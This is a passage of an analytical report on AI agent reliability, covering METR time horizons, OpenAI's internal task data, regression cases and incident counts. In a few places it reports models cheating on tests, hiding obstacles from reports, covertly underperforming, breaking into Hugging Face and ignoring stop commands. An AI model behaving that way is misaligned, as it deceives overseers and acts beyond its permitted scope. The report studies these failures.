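How far agents are from 99.9% accuracy depends on the length of the task, because an agent that hardly ever fails at a five-minute job may usually fail at a two-day one. Comparing METR's time horizons at different success rates can show how much shorter a task has to be for a model to complete it 80% or 99% of the time rather than 50%, and whether that gap is closing.

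### How METR fits a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people who complete it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so a single slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.

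METR then runs each agent on over a hundred tasks, currently six times per task, and a program grades the results. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. With a logarithm, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

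where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. To find the horizon at another success bar *s*, solve for *t*:

*t* = *h* × ((1 − *s*)/*s*)^(1/*b*).

On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 h 17 min, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model.

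### Claude Opus 4.5 at three success bars

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 h 49 min, the longest METR had measured at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two values imply a steepness *b* of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. For example, the odds fall from 4 to 1 at 27 minutes to about 2.7 to 1 at 54 minutes.

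A drop from nearly five hours to 27 minutes is larger than a simple theory of failure would predict. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes and then gives up his own earlier hypothesis that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work. The idea was that a task consists of many steps, any of which can go wrong. Success then decays like a radioactive substance. An agent with an even chance of getting through 289 minutes of work has a one-in-four chance of getting through twice as much, and in general

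*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

For an 80% chance of success, the task length *t* has to be 0.32 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of the 50% horizon *h*, which gives Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. For a 99% chance, the fraction is 0.0145.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve through the two measured values |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
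| 95% | 21 min | 2 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

The constant-rate model and the logistic curve give the same task length at 50% success, but their task lengths at 99% differ by a factor of more than 30. For a four-minute task, the constant-rate model predicts one failure in 100 attempts and the logistic curve predicts eight.

The measured 80% horizon clearly favours the second column, and Ord now accepts that failure rates decline as a task goes on. His old model, which assumed a constant failure rate, therefore overestimates agents' success on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and underestimates it on longer ones. A reanalysis by Gus Hamilton replaces the constant rate with a Weibull distribution, a standard survival model with one extra parameter, κ. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls with time if κ is lower. *The Half-Life Tax*, an individual's interactive page based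 on that work, gives κ values of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. For a 50% horizon of 4 h 49 min, that range puts the 99% horizon between 15 seconds and two and a half minutes.

One likely reason for the declining rate is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, a hypothetical agent might face equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, with a constant failure rate on each kind. If it has a 50% chance of completing 30 minutes of work on hard tasks and 20 hours on easy ones, its overall 50% horizon is just under two hours and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes. With a single constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 38 minutes. Most early failures are on hard tasks, so the runs still going after an hour or two are mostly on easy ones, and the agent appears to become less likely to fail. GPT-5's horizons were similar, at 2 h 17 min and 25 minutes,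 and it failed every time on a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon.

Even a curve that matches both measured values does not give a reliable 99% horizon. A Weibull curve through 4 h 49 min and 27 minutes puts it at 2.5 seconds, compared with seven seconds for the logistic curve. Both figures are extrapolations that depend on an assumption about the curve's shape below 27 minutes, and different reasonable assumptions give answers from a few seconds to a few minutes. Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of language models, is therefore right in his critique *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that nobody has data at 95% or 99%.

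METR explains on its tracker that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend much more on choices of method and on any broken tasks. METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

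The similar trends at 50% and 80% are weaker evidence about the 99% horizon than they appear, because METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve. Similar trends mean only that the curve's steepness has stayed about the same. If it has, the curve will also produce a parallel trend at 99%, whether or not it describes what happens there. The shared curve also means that the 80% horizon depends partly on how the model does on long tasks. If a model solves more long tasks but the same number of short ones, its curve gets flatter and its 80% horizon may hardly move. This fits The Decoder's comment that Opus 4.5 mainly shone on longer tasks.

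### A constant lag or a slower slope

If the 50% and 80% horizons double equally fast, the 80% horizon lags by a fixed time; if it doubles more slowly, the lag grows. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 4 h 49 min, which is 10.7 times its 80% horizon, or 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon should reach 4 h 49 min about 14 months after the 50% horizon did. The same calculation for the 99% horizon gives a lag of two years under the constant-rate model and nearly four years under the logistic curve.

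If the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon, the lag keeps growing. For example, if the 50% horizon doubled every four months and the 80% horizon every six, Opus 4.5's lag would be about 20 months, and a model released a year later would have a lag of 26 months.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Lag at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 9 months |
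| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 14 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | About 4 h | At least 4 | At least 8 months |

The values for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that reports METR's results. The 50% horizon for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives the model's 80% horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

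Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. At the end of 2025, this would have looked like good evidence that the 80% horizon was growing more slowly. Mythos Preview then raised the 80% horizon about ninefold, nearly to Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, less than five months after METR had added Opus 4.5 to its tracker. A constant lag of 14 months would have put that in early 2027. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks in between. The simplest explanation is that the wide ratio between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons was partly noise, and that the usual lag is nearer nine or ten months.

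Longer series also suggest that the 50% and 80% horizons are growing at similar rates. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole series and 89 days, or just under three months, from 2024 on. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon.

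A doubling time of 89 days multiplies a time horizon by 17 over a year, while one of 4.2 months multiplies it by 7. The slower growth is at the higher success threshold, but the threshold may have nothing to do with the difference, because AISI published its figure in May, after METR had corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting and added several newer models.

AISI's own cybersecurity tasks allow a fairer comparison because one team measured the 50% and 80% horizons at the same time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that both were doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. *The Half-Life Tax* reports that κ, the Weibull shape parameter, does not correlate with model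 size. In a Weibull model, the ratio between two horizons depends only on κ, so if larger models fail less often but in the same pattern over time, their 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate.

On benchmark tasks, then, a roughly constant lag fits the evidence better than a slower slope, at least up to 80%.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Results from real work are much less favourable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help, grouped by how long a person would need. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. An agent with a 50% horizon of many hours, as METR defines it, should do far better than that.

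Reported successes on long tasks often include human help. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September figures had needed human intervention. A success rate that counted those tasks would be more than twice the rate for agents working alone.

Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for unclear or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. An estimate from general benchmark scores, converted to METR's scale, is nearly nine hours, or 33 times the OpenAI figure. Naam initially saw no growth in task length at 80% success in OpenAI's first release, which covered January to July. He describes the growth from June to October as much slower than METR's trend.

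A rough calculation with METR's formula shows that success on long tasks can nearly triple while the 80% horizon barely moves. The calculation places each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draws a logistic curve through the two points for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
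| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The implied 50% horizon doubles every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the implied 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. This would happen if the curve of success rate against task length flattened as the model improved.

The last row, however, is sensitive to small changes in the data because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. If the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October had been 30% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, more than twice as long, even though the agents would have done worse. OpenAI's figures for long tasks are therefore solid evidence that agents improved in 2026 but weak evidence about the 80% horizon. Naam's estimate of 16 minutes may rest on better data than this calculation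 uses, but he writes that his adjustments also leave some uncertainty.

The two kinds of measurement differ in several ways, not all of which count against the benchmark. METR times people who have never seen the code before, more like new contractors than members of the team. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the area could be up to ten times faster. Even the full tenfold correction would only reduce nine hours to about 50 minutes, which closes most of the gap to 16 minutes.

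The tasks also differ. METR's are self-contained and well specified, with a clear test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. At OpenAI, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which is close to the 80% bar, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models.

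OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed the tasks they give to agents as models improved, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Harder requests could hide an improvement, as with Codex in 2025. People also learn which requests to avoid, which could make models appear to improve more than they did. Rerunning a fixed sample of old requests with each new model would separate changes in the models from changes in the requests.

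Until someone does that, the internal data are the better guide to what an agent can finish unattended in a research laboratory today, and METR's data are the better guide to how fast models improve on the same work. Neither dataset is enough to determine whether the task length at 80% success is growing more slowly in real use.

### Few long tasks, few timed people and broken tasks

METR's measurements become unreliable near the top of their range. Of the 228 tasks in the suite it used in 2026, only five take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which covers 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein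 describing the measurement as "extremely noisy". METR had no usable value for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

One argument for watching the 80% horizon more closely is that, as Marcus points out, the tasks still leave plenty of headroom at that success rate. An 80% horizon of four hours is well within the range of METR's tasks. The estimate still depends on the long tasks, though, because it comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon.

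The human completion times are a weakness at every success threshold. Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they depend on a very small and biased sample of people from METR's own circles. For some tasks, METR had no reliable times and used experts' estimates or the times from quality checks. If every time were double the true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would not change. A correction that applies equally to all tasks, such as the one for people new to the code, therefore shifts the level of METR's chart without changing its slope. If only the long tasks had inflated times, progress would look faster than it was as models reached them.

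Broken tasks shorten measured horizons most at high success thresholds. If 5% of tasks are impossible because of a faulty grader or a missing file, a model has to solve 52.6% of the sound tasks to reach a measured 50%, and 84.2% to reach a measured 80%. On the logistic curve for Opus 4.5, this would shorten the 50% horizon by about a sixth, to four hours, and the 80% horizon by nearly two-fifths, from 27 minutes to about 16. No model could score above 95%, so none would have a 99% horizon. Some of the gap between horizons at different thresholds may therefore come from flaws in the tests, and unclear requests may have the same effect in real work.

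METR replaced part of this approach in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. Models asked to design new evaluations for METR produced none that its staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

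## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Princeton and METR measurements average over many tasks, so they are little help in explaining why a particular product went wrong. The five failure cases are better evidence on causes. In all five, the models kept their capabilities or gained new ones while something else got worse or stayed bad. The cases differ mainly in where the fault lay, which largely determined how long the failure lasted and whether it came back.

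| Case | Where the fault lay | Who noticed | Time to find and fix | Capability meanwhile | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Post-training rewards | Users, and some testers before launch | About 5 days from release to rollback | Good results in OpenAI's offline tests | Yes, in a milder form |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Harness: a default setting, a bug and an instruction | Users | 47 days from the first change to the last repair | Anthropic launched a more capable model, Opus 4.7 | No sign of these three, but a different harness fault had occurred in January |
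| Hallucination | Rare facts in pre-training; grading that rewards guessing | Users, developers and outside testers | Never fully fixed | Rose | Yes, for example in o3 and the October update to GPT-6 Luna |
| Reward hacking | Post-training with graders that a model can fool | Mostly developers and outside testers | More than a year from METR's 2025 findings to GPT-6 Astra's low rates | Rose, though hacking distorted some scores | Yes, strongly in GPT-5.6 Sol |
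| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Probably post-training; OpenAI has not published the cause | OpenAI, before release | 50 days from news of the shelving to GPT-6.2 Astra | Rose | Partly: GPT-6.2 Astra leaves known obstacles out of its reports |

Four of the faults got past the usual tests, which either didn't cover them or rewarded them. The flattering model did better in OpenAI's A/B test, and Anthropic's tests missed a bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity. Most benchmarks give full marks to a lucky guess, and an automatic grader can give them to a hard-coded answer. By contrast, OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before release, probably helped by the new tests of scope it had built after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

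### Software faults are quick to reverse but slow to find

Once Anthropic knew what was wrong with Claude Code, it only had to change a setting, correct a bug and delete an instruction. Most of the delay came before that. The caching bug was live for 15 days, and Anthropic spent more than a week of that finding and confirming the cause. The compiler bug of 2025 went unnoticed for months because a workaround for another fault hid it.

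The lower effort default doesn't fit this pattern well. Anthropic knew what it had changed and could have reversed it at any time, but kept the new default for 34 days. The difficulty was deciding what users wanted, because the lower setting also gave faster answers.

GPT-4o doesn't fit well either. The fault was in the trained model, but OpenAI replaced the model in about a day because it still had the earlier version. A rollback can be fast whatever the cause, but it removes only what the update added, so the earlier version's milder flattery remained.

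### Faults that training rewards tend to return

Good behaviour in a trained model is less durable than a fix in ordinary code, which lasts until someone edits it and can be protected by an automatic test. Each new model goes through post-training again, often with new tasks and graders, and any of these may accidentally reward flattery, guessing or cheating. In Scale AI's audit, confirmed hacks were rare for GPT-5.1 but common for GPT-5.6 Sol. The low rate for GPT-5.1 therefore did not mean the problem was solved, though differences between test setups may explain part of the increase.

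Hallucination fits this pattern only partly, because some of it comes from missing information. Better rewards can train a model to abstain when asked for a stranger's birthday, but the model will still lack the information needed to give the date.

Reward hacking may prove to be an exception. OpenAI's two latest Astra models both have measured rates below 1%. If the next few generations also stay near zero on unfamiliar tasks, it will be wrong to say that reward hacking tends to return, at least at OpenAI. But the two models were released only 75 days apart, and their rates come from different tests.

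GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to classify without a published cause. Its successor apparently stays within scope better but still reports its work incompletely. Such a partial recovery would be equally consistent with faulty rewards and with a bad set of training examples, the cause OpenAI suspected when it investigated GPT-6 Astra.

### Some regressions are trade-offs

For every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more false ones. Whether that is a regression depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with the benefit of a correct one. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a false one loses *c* points, o3 scores 12 − 17*c* points more than o1, so it is better when *c* is below about 0.7. The penalty may be that low for someone who is collecting leads and will check each one, but probably not for someone who copies the answers into a report.

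Claude Code's lower effort setting shortened waits, and GPT-6.1 Astra gave up on hard tasks less often. A trade-off can help some users and hurt others. Claude Code users with simple requests got them done sooner, while those with hard problems may have got worse code with no benefit.

The caching bug was not a trade-off, because it made Claude forgetful without giving users anything in return.

GPT-6 Astra's overall level of capability does not require frequent guessing. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon matches Astra on Artificial Analysis' general ranking. But Argon's hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, is 15%, compared with 54% for Astra. The evidence on restraint is less clear, because OpenAI's tests and the UK AI Security Institute's gave opposite results for Astra.

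### Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Pro

Companies also withdraw models for reasons that have little to do with reliability. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government had barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

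The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. This weakness is a reliability problem in a broad sense, because Princeton's definition of reliability includes limited harm. But it was not a regression, since nobody claimed that Fable 5 was worse than an earlier model at anything. Anthropic also argues that the weakness was minor, because several less capable models could produce the same results. The company has an interest in playing it down, though the government lifted the controls after Anthropic improved the safeguards. The suspension was a legal restriction on who could use the model.

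The model's return may itself have caused a regression. Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and warned that it would flag harmless coding requests more often. Flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a benchmark group, reran its coding tests and saw the debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9. BridgeMind blamed the switch to Opus 4.8. Even if every request went to Opus 4.8, the switch would explain the drop only if that model scored as low as 25.9 on the same test, or if the test counted some flagged requests as failures. Nobody has independently verified the scores. A lower score is consistent with Anthropic's warning, but the size of the drop is doubtful.

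Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had said in May would arrive in June. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Google was taking time to improve the model's coding and changed the training data in late June, with disappointing results. Half a dozen current and former employees of Google's AI lab described poor morale that contributed to delayed releases, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes how Google kept releasing smaller models in the meantime. On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, and a spokesperson said the company no longer planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*. Engadget infers that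 Google chose to concentrate on Gemini 4.

On the available evidence, Gemini 3.5 Pro's weak coding was a shortfall in capability rather than a reliability failure. Google has not published test results that would settle this.

Companies also withdraw some products because the public dislikes them. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 Google Earth's AI feature lasted a day and an Instagram photo tool lasted a week. A count of withdrawn models and features would therefore mix withdrawals caused by reliability failures with those caused by export controls, weak coding and bad publicity.

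### Which failures reach the public

Much of the public record depends on what companies choose to disclose, so ranking companies by their known failures would partly rank them by how much they disclose. The three cases that concern a single product all involve OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies explained at least part of what had gone wrong. Google said much less about Gemini 3.5 Pro, which isn't evidence that its models are more reliable. In Gray Swan's comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash hacked far more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but reporting on responsible AI benchmarks remains sparse.

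Users also notice some failures far more often than others. They can easily spot praise for a soggy cereal café or a coding assistant that keeps repeating itself. But they may never notice a false birthday for an obscure person, and a function that works only on the visible tests may run for months before it fails. Suppose an obvious fault occurs 1,000 times and users report 10% of cases, while a hidden fault occurs 20,000 times and users report 0.1%. The hidden fault is 20 times as common but produces only 20 reports, compared with 100 for the obvious one.

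The amount of use matters as well:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported.

An agent can become more reliable and still produce more failures for people to report if its use grows fast enough. For example, an agent that does a million tasks and fails at 2% of them fails 20,000 times. If its failure rate halves while its use triples, it fails 30,000 times.

### What incident databases count

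The AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media reports about AI mishaps (Booth, TIME, 2026), recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. If the use of AI doubled over that year and reporting habits stayed the same, incidents per use fell by 22%. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes part of the growth in incidents to wider deployment.

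The totals also depend on when editors find old events. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database keeps updating its figures for past years. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 109 new entries for February to April 2026, and his next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 for May to July, a rise of 36%. Atherton, who edits the database, cautions against treating clusters in the list as measures of how often harm occurred. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because he searched back through its local news after noticing manipulated media around an election. Another concerns earthquake alerts that Google failed to send in February 2023.

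Most of the 148 entries have little to do with unreliable frontier models. Scams, influence operations and synthetic sexual images account for 64, or 43%, and in most of these the AI did what its user wanted. Another 18 involve robotaxis, delivery robots and other systems in the physical world. The group closest to this report's topic consists of 19 failures in legal filings and other formal records, many of which are invented citations or quotations.

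Another 11 entries involve agents or cybersecurity. In one, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop, which is a failure to stay within scope. But the same group includes criminals' use of AI for phishing and extortion. Other groups also contain some reliability failures. In one entry on political influence, Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified a genuine photograph from the war in Iran.

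A database built from news reports will also miss most everyday failures, such as a coding assistant that wastes a programmer's afternoon.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs its own monitor of media reports. Its count reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, so the two must use very different methods. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall even when the number of reports about it rises. For example, if privacy went from 30 of 300 reports a month to 45 of 600, its share would drop from 10% to 7.5%.

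To turn any of these counts into a failure rate, researchers would need to know how often people used the systems and what share of failures reached the news. Developers could supply the usage figures. To estimate how many failures go unreported, someone would have to check a random sample of ordinary use.

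## How far setbacks should change a forecast of AI progress

A forecaster who reads that OpenAI has withheld a model, or that Claude Code got worse, has to decide whether to expect slower progress. The answer depends on what is being forecast and on how surprising the news would be if progress were continuing as before.

### Four kinds of forecast

Forecasts of "AI progress" may refer to benchmark scores, the length of tasks models can complete, the automation of AI research, or wide economic use. Unreliability affects these to very different degrees.

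| Forecast | How much a reliability failure matters |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Little, unless the failure distorts the score, as reward hacking does |
| Task horizons | More at an 80% success bar than at 50%, and probably most at 99% |
| Automation of AI research | Depends on how cheaply researchers can check or repeat an agent's work |
| Wide economic use | A great deal wherever nobody checks the work |

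OpenAI delayed a product when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But the model was better at complex tasks than its predecessor, so the news, if anything, supported forecasts of rising benchmark scores.

AI research can tolerate many failures. A laboratory can have ten agents run the same experiment and keep the one result that holds up, as long as results are easy to check. An airline can't use this method to charge passengers, because every attempt would take a real payment. Failures that nobody notices are harmful even in research, as when GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance delayed a safety project for days.

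Customers have kept paying for frontier AI despite its unreliability. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Revenue is a loose measure of automation, though, because sales of assistants whose work people check can grow quickly long before anyone trusts agents to work alone.

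### The case that reliability sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the Princeton study, call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so it could still transform the economy. They say developers first have to turn a capability into a dependable product, and then people and organisations have to adapt to it. Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, suggest that unreliability is partly why agents have had no rapid effect on the labour market.

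Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on disappointing models. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that readers whom GPT-5 nudged towards their view may not have understood it. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still considers the framework correct unless some discontinuity breaks it. His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which then build better ones. He takes this possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

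Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's AI team, said in 2025 that each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. His remark predates the models of 2026.

A constant amount of work per nine means that the failure rate falls exponentially, which is less pessimistic than the claim sounds. How slow this is depends on how long each nine takes, which we can estimate roughly from the evidence in earlier sections. The odds of failure are the number of failures per success, so an agent that succeeds half the time has odds of 1. On the logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.5, each doubling of the time horizon cuts the odds of failure on a fixed task by a third. If the horizon doubles every four months, the odds fall tenfold in 5.7 doublings, or 23 months. Above 90% success, a tenfold fall in the odds adds almost exactly one nine. The table gives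 the same measure for two other sets of results.

| Evidence | Odds of failure | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons doubling every four months | Down by a third per doubling | 23 months |
| Princeton's two benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 | From 5.0 to 0.41 in 25 months | 23 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks of 2–4 hours, March to October 2026 | From 3.3 to 1.2 in 7 months | 15 months |

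Sceptics and extrapolators therefore differ less in their data than in their conclusions. If failure rates fall tenfold every 23 months, an agent with GPT-5.5's average success rate of 71% would reach 90% in about 13 months, 99.9% in five years and 99.999% in nearly nine. Much of the disagreement about dates is about which of these success rates useful automation requires.

Progress could be slower or faster than projected. The Princeton comparison overstates the pace because Claude 3 Haiku was a small model, and the last failures may be the strangest and hardest to remove. But if AI speeds up research, the work for each additional nine would take less time. The projection also covers only success rates. Consistency, the part of reliability that improved least in the Princeton study, might not follow the same path.

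In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Gary Marcus (2026) writes that many studies finding poor returns on AI seem to confirm his warnings about reliability. He allows that there is an argument that things are improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Poor returns are weak evidence for this view, because firms that have not yet reorganised their work would see poor returns even from a dependable agent. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) also notes that the effects on employment have been more modest than some people expected, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account just as well.

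In November, Marcus told the interviewer Gustavo Entrala that companies have stopped relying on larger models alone and now surround them with conventional programming, but don't want to admit it. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) examines the claim. On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code. Researchers estimated that 98.4% of it is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

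However, a component's share of a system's code does not measure how much it contributes to the system's ability. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol in the same minimal harness, so that gain came from the model. Astra scored higher still in OpenAI's own harness, which supports Marcus's view that much of the improvement comes from ordinary software. If he is right, that is a reason to expect faster progress on reliability, because developers can change a harness far more quickly than they can train a model.

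### The case for extrapolating

Some forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, extend the trend in time horizons and treat unreliability as a delay. If the 80% horizon follows the 50% horizon at a roughly constant distance, requiring higher reliability postpones automation but doesn't prevent it.

The strongest new evidence for fast progress came on 5 November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR studied internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased models, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research and saw no significant bottleneck for the next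 12 months, though it warns that it may have missed one.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Anthropic itself told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

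The size of the acceleration is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of the conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

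The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, summarises comments from some sceptics. They respond that Anthropic's gains seem to follow its spending on computing power, which is growing even faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But companies also spend on computing power for experiments and for running agents, so this answers only part of the objection.

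Another of METR's findings helps the sceptics more than it may seem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet progress had only doubled. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at a share *s* of the work and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

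overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/12),

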